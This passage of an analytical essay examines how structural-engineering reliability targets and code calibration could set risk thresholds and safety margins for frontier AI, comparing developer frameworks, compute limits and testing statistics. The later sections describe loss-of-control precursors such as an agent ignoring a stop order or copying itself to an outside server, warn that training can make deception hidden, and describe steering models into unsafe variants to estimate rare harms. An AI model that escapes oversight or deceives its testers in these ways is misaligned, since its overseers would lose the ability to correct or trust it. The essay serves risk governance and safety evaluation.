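| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 9,300) | 4.2 (1 in 75,000) | 4.4 (1 in 185,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 75,000) | 4.4 (1 in 185,000) | 4.7 (1 in 770,000) |

The middle entry, 4.2, is for the most common situation, such as an ordinary office or apartment building. The consequence class depends on the total cost of building and failure divided by the cost of building alone. Consequences are minor if this ratio is below 2, moderate if it is 2 to 5, and large if it is 5 to 10. If the ratio is above 10 and the absolute loss is also large, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis and warns that the conclusion might be not to build.

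JCSS also advises a lower reliability target where loads or strengths are very uncertain, because high reliability is then prohibitively expensive. This makes sense for earthquakes, but for a new technology it would allow engineers to accept more failures when they understand the technology less.

American designers worked for decades with reliability targets that ASCE 7 did not publish until its 2010 edition. Modern Steel Construction's *The Performance Basis for ASCE 7-10* (2010) reproduces the table. Risk Category I covers structures such as storage sheds, II covers most buildings, III includes places where many people gather, and IV includes hospitals.

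| Type of member failure | I | II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sudden nor spreading | 2.5 (1 in 8,000) | 3.0 (1 in 33,000) | 3.25 (1 in 80,000) | 3.5 (1 in 200,000) |
| Sudden or spreading | 3.0 (1 in 33,000) | 3.5 (1 in 200,000) | 3.75 (1 in 500,000) | 4.0 (1 in 1.4 million) |
| Sudden and spreading | 3.5 (1 in 200,000) | 4.0 (1 in 1.4 million) | 4.25 (1 in 4 million) | 4.5 (1 in 10 million) |

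The β values cover 50 years, while the probabilities are for one year. The magazine misprints two of the probabilities beside a β of 3.5 as 5 in 100,000, which is ten times too high. The 2022 edition still uses a β of 3.0 for the gradual failure of a member in an ordinary building.

Most of the difference between JCSS's target of 4.2 and ASCE 7's 3.0 comes from the different periods they cover. As annual probabilities of failure, they are 1 in 75,000 and 1 in 33,000, a difference of only about a factor of two. Eurocode, the European code, has a target of 4.7 over one year or 3.8 over 50 years. Köhler could not find a document that explains where the 4.7 came from, and in his calculations, designs that follow the code's factors do not reach it.

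Publishing the targets let engineers with unusual designs skip the printed factors. Since 2010 they may instead show, by analysis or testing, that a design is at least as reliable as one that follows the factors, though the local authority must still approve it. A standards body for AI could similarly let developers either pass the simple margin or prove directly that a system meets the target.

### What the probabilities leave out

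JCSS's targets exclude failures due to human error or ignorance, which Galambos blamed for actual structural failures. A target of 1 in 75,000 is therefore a poor forecast of how many buildings will fall down. JCSS pairs its targets with a requirement for quality assurance, such as supervision of design and construction, which is supposed to prevent gross errors.

The calculation can also leave out a natural hazard. In December 2021 a tornado in Mayfield, Kentucky, badly damaged a candle factory while many employees were reportedly inside. According to Structure magazine, a tornado that strong strikes a given site there about once in 100,000 years. The tornado rules added to ASCE 7 in 2022 cover only weaker storms, and only buildings in Risk Categories III and IV.

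Engineers and philosophers disagree about what follows from such omissions. Freudenthal regarded the probability of failure as the only rational measure of safety. Vrouwenvelder says that a Bayesian analysis, which treats probability as a degree of belief, should in principle handle every uncertainty. He acknowledges, though, that designers still rely on quality assurance and on robustness, which is a structure's capacity to survive local damage. Doorn and Hansson reply that in most applications the uncertainties are too great for the analysis to yield an objective probability.

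Elishakoff, in a book on safety factors and reliability, seeks a middle ground between these positions. He presents ways to estimate a safety factor without knowing the exact shape of the distributions of stress and strength, and he proposes another factor that uses no probabilities. This would help because, as Ghosn and colleagues describe, engineers have few full-scale tests and few records of extreme hazards, so they know least about the tails of the distributions, where failures occur.

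Defenders of calibration can accept this, because they use the probabilities to compare designs, as the National Bureau of Standards advised. Sørensen takes the same view when the inputs are largely subjective. Köhler goes further and calls it a misconception to treat failure probability as a property of a structure, because it is a property of the analysis and changes with the assumptions.

Köhler also shows why leaving out human error need not distort the cost calculation. Suppose mistakes bring down 10 in 100,000 buildings a year, however strong the beams are. In the earlier example, the true failure probability rises from 6 in 100,000 to 16 in 100,000. The best k is still about 2.6, because the calculation depends only on the failures that stronger beams can prevent.

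This is a good defence of β for choosing between similar designs, but a weaker one for deciding whether to build something at all, because that decision depends on the total risk. The same reasoning also rules out applying a β of 4.2 from office buildings to an AI system, since the number means little without the load and strength models behind it. Nuclear regulators have long experience with such numbers and treat them carefully. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Guidance for the Definition and Application of Probabilistic Safety Criteria* (2010) describes safety goals as valuable for interpreting a risk assessment but says that strict use is usually avoided because of the uncertainties.

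### Why AI cannot copy its own practice

Existing practice can be used to set a target failure rate only if people have used the existing designs long enough to trust them. Some narrow AI tools nearly meet this condition because they replace an established procedure. For example, a hospital could require a diagnostic system to miss no more tumours than its doctors do. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, has no such record because developers replace the models within months and some of the feared failures have never happened. If a committee adopted the average risk of current models as its target, it would be approving that risk without evidence that it is acceptable.

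*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many developers now judge a model by its marginal risk, the increase over a chosen baseline, and that they choose different baselines. If the baseline is the risk from models already available, it rises with every release, and the accepted risk can grow by accident. A rule that lets each new model add 10% to the existing risk would let the total double after about seven releases, even though every model had passed.

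The cost calculation is hard to apply too. It requires knowing how much a wider margin would reduce the probability of failure, which nobody has measured for frontier AI. It also requires a value for the benefits, many of which, such as basic scientific advances, may never appear in a company's revenue. A limit on risk to life avoids some of these problems but raises the question of whose willingness to pay should count. A building endangers people in one country, but a model released in the United States could contribute to deaths in other countries, such as Mali.

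### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose a procedure that closely resembles code calibration. They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which specifies what a model may be able to do before the developer must add safeguards. The risk threshold is the better measure in principle, but capabilities are much easier to test. They therefore recommend using the first to help set the second:

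1. Define the acceptable risk.
2. Build risk models, which trace the paths from a model's capabilities to harm.
3. Find the capabilities at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.
4. Use those capabilities as the thresholds for routine decisions.

Suppose a regulator allows AI to raise the yearly chance of a major cyberattack by 1 in 1,000, and analysts expect 20 capable groups to attempt one each year. A model may then raise each group's chance of success by about 1 in 20,000. The capability threshold should be the test score at which experts estimate the model gives that much help. Developers would then check only the score, as a designer checks only the printed load factor.

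The analogy is incomplete. A printed load factor determines whether a beam passes, but Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates only to inform decisions, because the estimates are still unreliable. They also warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. AI developers often assess their own products, whereas the National Bureau of Standards had no commercial interest in steel or concrete. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the threshold.

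An acceptable level of risk can be chosen by observing the risks people accept in everyday life, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators appear to have copied other industries. Many have settled on a risk of death of 1 in a million per year for an individual, but they agree much less about disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, acceptable annual probabilities range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, so an AI regulator could find a precedent for almost any target in that range.

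By the end of 2025, developers had done little to define failure or specify how rare it must be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 3% for defining its risk tolerance. The framework refers to "severe harm" and an "acceptable" level of risk without defining either. Under the evaluation's criteria, a framework should set a maximum risk for each domain, preferably as a probability together with a severity, such as deaths or economic damage.

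In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared the main developers' cyber thresholds and called for quantitative limits. One of the few numerical thresholds they list comes from the company Magic. It applies if a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to discover unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. It also applies if an attacker with the skills of a talented undergraduate, three months and $1 million would have a "substantial chance" of breaking such infrastructure. The threshold gives figures for the attacker's resources and savings, but not for the probability of success. Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, which combine many uncertain pieces of evidence into one estimate, and illustrate them with phishing, but they do not propose a definitive limit.

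### How other fields compare

In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor compares AI with oil refining. In a well-run refinery, the highest risk that managers routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. The essay also describes a case with much higher stakes, the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Before they had calculated the chance of this, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave the project if it was above 3 in a million.

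For AI, the essay uses a 2023 survey in which experts gave a median estimate of 5% or 10% for human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. The lower figure is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence and a massive investment in alignment research might together cut the risk by a factor of up to 1,000. Even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave a risk of 5 in 100,000, about 17 times the limit.

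The essay describes this comparison as rough. The survey estimate covers a whole field and is not an annual rate, and the calculation ignores the benefits of AI. The survey answers are also opinions about something that has never happened, whereas refinery engineers have decades of records. But even correcting the estimate by a factor of 100 would not close the gap. The author also knew of no major AI lab that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards.

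The units in such comparisons vary as much as the numbers:

| Setting | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft, failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | Flight-hour |
| UK nuclear plant, death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 | Plant-year |
| Refinery, one death from a single source | About 1 in 10,000 | Year |
| NASA crewed flight, loss of the crew | 1 in 270 | Mission |
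| Compton, ignition of the atmosphere | 3 in a million | The whole project |

### Per year or per use

For AI, changing the unit can change the requirement by many orders of magnitude. If a system fails with probability p on each of n uses a year, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in the year is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately n × p when the result is small

Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of failure per year, and people use the system a billion times a year. Each use may then fail with a probability of only 10⁻⁶ / 10⁹ = 10⁻¹⁵. That corresponds to a β of about 7.9, far above anything in the JCSS or ASCE 7 tables. Testing 10¹⁵ uses would take about 32 years at a million per second. Even a per-use failure rate of one in a million would produce about 1,000 failures a year.

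The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ depends on failures being independent, which they often aren't in AI systems because every copy of a model shares the same flaws. If a model has a one in a million chance of containing a flaw that makes it fail on 1% of uses, and otherwise never fails, then its average per-use probability of failure is 10⁻⁸, ten million times higher than 10⁻¹⁵. Yet with a billion uses a year, the yearly probability of failure is still one in a million, because a flawed model is practically certain to fail at least once. Dividing the yearly limit by the number of uses is always safe, but it can be far stricter than necessary. Structural engineers have the same problem when they convert annual targets to 50-year ones, because a weak beam stays weak from year to year.

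A per-use limit suits separate harms that a developer can count, such as instances of bad medical advice. For a single catastrophe, an annual limit is more meaningful, and it should cover all the systems that could cause the catastrophe. If 20 developers are each allowed an annual risk of one in a million, the public faces a risk of about 20 in a million. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months as a natural period for a business, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years and would fall outside it.

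### A failure one can check and one that nobody can yet

Some AI failures are as easy to define as an overloaded beam. If a hospital assistant must never recommend more of a drug than the maximum dose on the label, the limit state is a recommendation above that dose. Two examiners who read the same answer will nearly always agree on whether it failed, and the hospital can count failures per million answers. When a harmful output is this specific, evaluators can set a target for how rare it must be and use later evidence to check whether the system meets it.

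Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight and causes harm on a large scale, has no comparable event to count. People disagree about which event would mark it. It could be an agent ignoring one instruction to stop, copying itself to an outside server, or gaining enough influence that nobody could shut it down. The framework that scored 3% had no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

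The failure might also be hidden. Reliability engineers distinguish hidden failures, such as a flat spare tyre in the boot, from evident ones, such as a flat tyre on the road. The MIRI essay warns that training a model to pass tests for deception can also make it better at deceiving, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one.

A committee could do what the 1980 team did with earthquakes and link the failure it fears to one it can check. For AI, the checkable failure might be a recognisable precursor, such as an agent copying itself without permission. If the limit for loss of control is one in a million per year, and experts judge that 1 in 100 unauthorised copies would lead to it, the target for unauthorised copying is 1 in 10,000 per year. Investigators can look for copies, but the 1 in 100 is a judgement. If the true figure is 1 in 10, a system that exactly meets its target carries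 ten times the permitted risk.

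## Choosing the simple check: margins already used or proposed for AI

A target failure rate gives a developer nothing to check from day to day. A structural engineer compares a factored load with a strength, and an AI developer needs something just as routine. Most candidates fit one pattern:

s + m ≤ T

Here s is a measured quantity such as a test score, T is the limit it must not cross, and m is the safety margin, which calibration would set. Regulators, developers and researchers have used or proposed several rules of this kind, but a committee could not calibrate all of them.

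### What a rule needs before anyone can calibrate it

The measurement has to take little effort, because the purpose is to spare most developers the rigorous analysis. Risk also has to rise steadily with s, so that a wider margin always makes a passing system safer. For steel beams, more strength always means a higher β, so the 1980 team could work out how much strength gave a β of exactly 3.0.

The rule must also be hard to reinterpret. Two competent assessors should get the same s for the same system, just as two engineers using the same building code get the same nominal snow load. Otherwise a developer can gain as much by redefining the test as by making the system safer. Finally, the rule needs a number that a committee can change without rewriting the rest of the rule.

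### The EU Code: a required margin of no stated size

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the closest thing to an official safety margin for AI. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models. Developers divide each serious risk into measurable tiers, based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable, using a safety margin that allows for three kinds of error:

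- The source of the risk may change, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example if testers fail to draw out everything the model can do.
- The safeguards may fail, for example if someone circumvents or disables them.

The measure requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify a size or a method for finding one. Even a developer that has estimated all three errors could therefore arrive at very different margins. Suppose it estimates them at 6, 8 and 5 points on a 100-point capability test. Adding them gives a margin of 19 points. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares, as the 1980 team did for live load, gives about 11. The first method suits errors that tend to occur together, and the second suits independent ones. The example also assumes that a failing safeguard can be expressed in points on a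 capability test, and it is far from clear how to do that.

Under Measure 7.2, the developer must justify its acceptance of the risk in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. The report must detail the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The AI Office could therefore collect the margins that developers already use and estimate how much safety each one provides, as the 1980 team did with existing designs.

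Public documents give less guidance on how large the margin should be. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists the same three kinds of error but gives no number. It also warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly to real-world harm, and a committee would need that mapping to calculate a margin. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises Measure 4.1 as requiring measurable thresholds for acceptable risk. The measure itself is less demanding. It requires capability tiers but makes risk estimates optional, so a developer could define its tiers without stating a probability.

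The Code also contains a different simple check, which is closer to calibration. Developers may assess a new model more lightly if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In METR's version, the new model must score no higher than the reference on quick capability tests, apart from a negligible error ε:

s_new ≤ s_reference + ε

The new model must also bring no new risk scenarios and no other known change that would add material risk. The reference is normally a model that has passed a full assessment, so the rule follows the structural engineers' practice of doing one elaborate analysis and then many simple comparisons. However, a model released before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without that assessment if the developer knows it well and has no reason to consider its risk unacceptable. The rule also does not require a failure probability for the reference, so a committee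 would have nothing to fit ε to. Attaching an estimated probability to each reference model would provide the missing value.

### Limits on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is very easy to check. A standard approximation is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which the developer can calculate before training starts.

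That model would just exceed the AI Act's limit of 10²⁵ operations. Above this limit, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the developer must evaluate it, test it against attack and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used 10²⁶ operations as a trigger for reporting to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define the models it covers. SB 53 requires large developers of such models to publish a safety framework. They can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

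Neither number came from a target failure rate. The American figure was to apply only until the Department of Commerce set its own conditions. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter judge the European figure by how many models exceed it. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, and they warn that hundreds of models may pass 10²⁵ within a few years. Counting models is a sensible way to plan a regulator's workload, but it does not measure how dangerous a model at the limit is.

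Compute limits are easy to apply, adjustable and fairly hard to reinterpret. Their link to risk is weak, because two models trained with equal compute can differ in data, training methods, tools and safeguards. A compute limit determines which models need a closer assessment, much as ASCE 7's risk categories determine which target a building must meet. Unlike a safety factor, it does not determine whether a model passes.

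### Buffers below capability thresholds

Most developers' policies compare test results with capability thresholds, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes. A buffer makes the developer act before the model reaches a threshold. The clearest numerical example comes from the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023 and no longer in force.

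Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computation. The company planned to run its tests after every fourfold increase. It aimed to design them so that they would raise a warning at a sixth of the dangerous level:

E_warning = E_danger / 6

Suppose a model falls just short of the warning level in one round of tests. By the next round its effective compute has grown fourfold, and it is still below the dangerous level by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5. That factor of 1.5 had to cover any training that continued during the tests and any error in the tests. The buffer therefore had to be larger than four, but this calculation doesn't show that six was enough.

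The buffer was also hard to verify. Anthropic stated it in effective compute but scored its tests by the share of tasks a model completed, so an outsider needed a way to convert between them. The 2023 policy set the dangerous level of autonomy at 50% success on a list of tasks. A later Anthropic report, quoted in the online discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, put its warning line at 50% success on a suite of five tasks. One reader, commenting on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, could only guess that the warning line was supposed to be at least six times below the real limit in effective compute.

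In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its numerical buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the test results. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer the policy should require. A calibration would have to provide that missing basis for setting the buffer.

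The version that took effect in July 2026 has no numerical buffer, although its threshold for automated AI research contains numbers. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubled progress would mean growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. At the normal rate, the old sixfold buffer would equal about ten months of progress.

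A committee could add a margin here by requiring action when progress is one and a half times as fast, which is growth of about 27 in a year. It is hard to agree on what to measure, though. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026 and said that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it decided that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Before then, two assessors with the same data could easily have disagreed about that case.

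Google DeepMind's early frameworks treated the buffer as a matter of timing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from 2024, promised early-warning tests that would leave "an adequate safety buffer" below each critical capability level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, from 2025, defined an alert threshold that signals when a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In symbols, the developer raises the alert unless

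s + g × t ≤ T

where g is the expected growth in the score per month and t is the number of months until the next tests. If the limit is 70 points, the score grows by 3 points a month and the tests are four months apart, the alert threshold is 58. Google DeepMind said that it might test more often or move the threshold if faster progress made the buffer inadequate. This is a useful form because the developer can later check its estimate of g against what happened. It leaves out errors in the tests, though, and the two descriptions do not specify how large an adequate buffer is.

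The latest version, 3.1, dates from April 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) says, on a page since updated for that version, that it still applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. A rule applied this way is hard for others to reproduce.

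OpenAI's policy suggests a margin that depends on uncertainty. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High level of capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical level, which could open unprecedented ones. In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this conclusion on internal tests and expert assessments. The company was therefore responding to what the model might be able to do, as well as to the best estimate of its capability.

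Such a rule could be written as

s + k × σ ≤ T

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in s, and k sets how sure the developer must be. Suppose testers estimate a model's capability at 60 points, with a standard deviation of 5, and the limit is 70. The limit is two standard deviations away, so if the errors follow the bell curve, there is a 2.3% chance that the true capability exceeds it. A developer that tolerates a 5% chance needs a margin of 8.2 points, and the model passes. One that tolerates only 1% needs 11.6 points, and the model fails.

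The words "cannot rule out" do not determine which of these developers is right. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework hardly discusses the tests and is not much of a commitment without a level of assurance. Stating a value of k would address part of that criticism, but it would describe only the chance of misjudging a capability. The chance of harm at the limit would need a separate estimate.

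### Buffers modelled on bank capital

Bank regulators require more capital from banks with riskier assets, so that the protection grows with the danger. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes something similar for models that developers use internally. The main measure, effective compute-at-risk, is

ECAR = C × A × R

C is effective training compute. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

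In Mehta's hypothetical example, a developer trains a research agent with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Assessors put its autonomy at 0.70 and its reach at 0.15, which gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. The rule uses these upper values, which give 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put the agent in the strictest tier, which begins at 5 × 10²⁵. The developer would have avoided this tier if the assessors had been able to confirm their best estimates.

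Models in that tier also need at least 1,000 weighted hours of red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. The agent has had 1,680 hours, which come to 588 after weighting. The developer's own team worked 1,200 of them, and each of those counts as 0.3 hours because the team is not independent. The developer could make up the shortfall with about 1,370 more hours from its own team, or 412 from a fully independent team with full access to the model. A third measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The agent scores 0.62 and needs 0.75, so it has to work in a more isolated network, and the developer may not give it more users or tools until independent evaluators have examined it.

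This is the most fully specified of the candidate simple checks, and it penalizes secrecy. But a higher ECAR does not always mean higher risk, because the scale for autonomy moves with the industry. If another developer released an agent twice as autonomous as the current leader, the research agent's upper value for autonomy would fall from 0.85 to about 0.43. Its ECAR would drop to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it would leave the strictest tier even though the agent itself had not changed. Mehta considers the moving scale appropriate for supervising a whole industry, but a fixed scale would be better for a fixed target failure rate.

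Mehta describes the weights and cut-offs as illustrative and leaves their calibration to a pilot. Mehta also raises a serious objection to the proposal, which is that ratios and tiers could look rigorous, and so give false assurance, without the conditions that make them work in banking. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but AI capability has no equivalent balance sheet. Mehta responds by treating the three measures as estimates that the pilot could prove wrong. This is reasonable as long as nobody relies on the illustrative cut-offs in the meantime.

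### Perplexity as a yardstick

A committee could also limit how well a model may predict text, because models that predict text better tend to be more capable. The usual measure of this skill is perplexity.

Testers calculate it from the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens that actually come next in a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum, and a margin would require the developer to stop somewhat above it. The test takes little compute, gives a continuous score, and doesn't need experts to grade answers. Anthropic's 2023 policy named cross-entropy loss as one way to track effective compute, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale.

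The link to risk is weaker, because perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, can make it better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer could then stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous, and no choice of margin would correct that.

Perplexity also leaves room for reinterpretation, because the score depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into tokens. The rule would have to specify both. Even then, a developer might train a model to predict the chosen text badly while keeping its other abilities. A committee would also need evidence of how much risk goes with each perplexity value before it could set the limit.

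### Which check to take forward

The candidates fail in different places:

| Check | Cheap to measure | Risk rises with it | Hard to reinterpret | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code's safety margin | Depends on the tests chosen | Depends on the tests chosen | No | No number set |
| Comparison with a reference model | Yes | Partly | Partly | Acceptance of the reference model |
| Compute limit | Yes | Loosely | Mostly | Number of models caught (EU), interim figure (US) |
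| Anthropic's sixfold buffer, 2023–24 | No | Probably | No | Had to exceed the fourfold test interval |
| Google DeepMind's alert threshold, 2025 | Moderately | Probably | Partly | Expected progress before the next tests |
| OpenAI's "cannot rule out" | No | Probably | No | No confidence level in the phrase |
| Mehta's ECAR | Moderately | Not always | Partly | Illustrative |
| Perplexity limit | Yes | Loosely | Only with fixed text and tokens | No number set |

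None of these numbers rests on an estimated failure probability, but a committee could build a better check from the parts. Google DeepMind's alert threshold allows for progress between tests, and the rule suggested by OpenAI's announcement allows for error in the tests. Together they give

s + g × t + k × σ ≤ T

In the earlier example, the model had a score of 60, a standard deviation of 5 and a limit of 70, and it passed when the developer tolerated a 5% chance of error. If its score also grows by 1 point a month and the next tests are three months away, the total is 60 + 3 + 8.2, or 71.2, and the model fails.

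The committee would have to specify the test, how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities, and how to calculate g and σ. Developers could then apply the rule with a few lines of arithmetic. The remaining number to calibrate would be k, which corresponds to the printed safety factor.

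## Choosing the rigorous analysis: what can be proved or estimated about AI, and at what cost

To calibrate k, a committee needs a slower, more trustworthy analysis of the same AI systems. For steel beams, this was the β calculation. For AI, researchers can count failures in tests, estimate the rate of failures too rare to count, prove statements mathematically, or combine expert judgements about how harm might occur. Only some of these methods produce a failure probability, and some quickly become impractical as the target gets stricter.

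### Counting failures

The most direct method is to run the system n times and count the failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible, testers set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million runs therefore takes about three million clean runs. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers then need about 4.7 million runs in total, with no second failure.

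The cost depends on the length of a run. Three million short answers at one cent each cost $30,000. Three million long tasks by an AI agent at $10 each cost $30 million, and the developer would have to pay again for the next model.

Stricter targets are out of reach. For the aircraft limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours, the formula requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying by one aircraft. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concludes that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at life-critical levels because they require impractically large amounts of testing. It also finds that reliability growth models, which project future reliability from the failures seen as programmers fix faults, do not avoid this problem. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software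 Reliability* similarly finds that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

A short calculation shows how modest. Suppose that, before testing, every failure probability from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m runs are also clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After three million clean tests, the chance of another three million clean runs is only about 50%, and the chance of a billion more is about 0.3%. Someone who already had good reasons to trust the system would get higher figures, but the extra confidence would come from those reasons, not the tests.

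### How many independent tests a benchmark contains

The 3/n bound assumes independent runs, but AI test results often depend on each other. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, illustrates this. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

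The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of the four variants, and the same five models averaged 86%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families.

The fall would have been steeper if all 16 tries had been independent. A model that is right 97% of the time would then get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did better because their failures are concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of questions and all four right on 97.5%, so its results were mixed on only 0.4% of questions. But failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail its close variants.

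Testers therefore have to decide what to count as n. Suppose a model answered all 3,264 tries correctly. If testers count every try, the upper bound on its failure probability is 0.09%. The bound rises to 0.55% if they count each question once, and to 2.2% if they count each family once. Since repeated tries mostly give the same result and variants often do not, 0.55% is probably the most reasonable bound, and it is six times the one a careless tester would report by counting every try.

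Even that bound would apply only to the benchmark. While writing the test, Kelly and colleagues kept questions that at least one model had failed, so the scores do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

Grading errors also make very low failure rates hard to measure. An AI judge marked the answers, and an audit found that about 3% of those marked wrong might be defensible, which is roughly 0.3% of all answers. Errors at that rate hardly matter when models fail on several percent of tries. To measure a failure rate of one in a million with such a judge, people would have to recheck every apparent failure. Harmful answers that a judge passes as safe are a bigger problem, because nobody has a reason to look at them again.

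Some safety engineers object to giving software a failure rate at all. Hardware parts fail at random as they wear out or radiation strikes them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that software failures are systematic because they come from faults in the design, and that measuring random failures does little to uncover them. The repeated failures on particular questions in Humanity's First Exam fit this description.

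A failure probability can still be meaningful, because users' inputs arrive unpredictably even if the fault does not change. But the probability applies to the system on one stream of inputs, and it changes when the stream does. Khlaaf recommends first defining an operational design domain, the specific conditions in which the system should work properly. A committee would also need one to decide where the n test inputs should come from.

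### Estimating failures too rare to count

Researchers can reduce the number of runs by testing a version of the system that fails more often and then correcting for the difference. This is importance sampling, one of the specialised sampling methods that structural engineers also use. For a fixed question to a language model, the estimate is

P(harmful) ≈ average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here x is a response from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, and h(x) is 1 if a judge finds it harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model gives x with probability p(x), and the unsafe version with probability q(x).

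Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so once in five. If the ratio p/q is the same for every harmful response, it is 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. Out of 500 responses from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful, so the estimate of the original model's harmful response rate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. The typical error is about 9% of that rate. Plain sampling would need about 1.25 million responses to get the same error.

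Real savings are smaller because the ratio varies between responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain testing. They made the unsafe versions by activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal signals while it generates text. The pattern came from comparing the average signals for safe and unsafe examples. They kept the unsafe version close to the original, for instance by using it to generate only the first few words.

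Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. For each request, they compared one answer, built by choosing the most likely word at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

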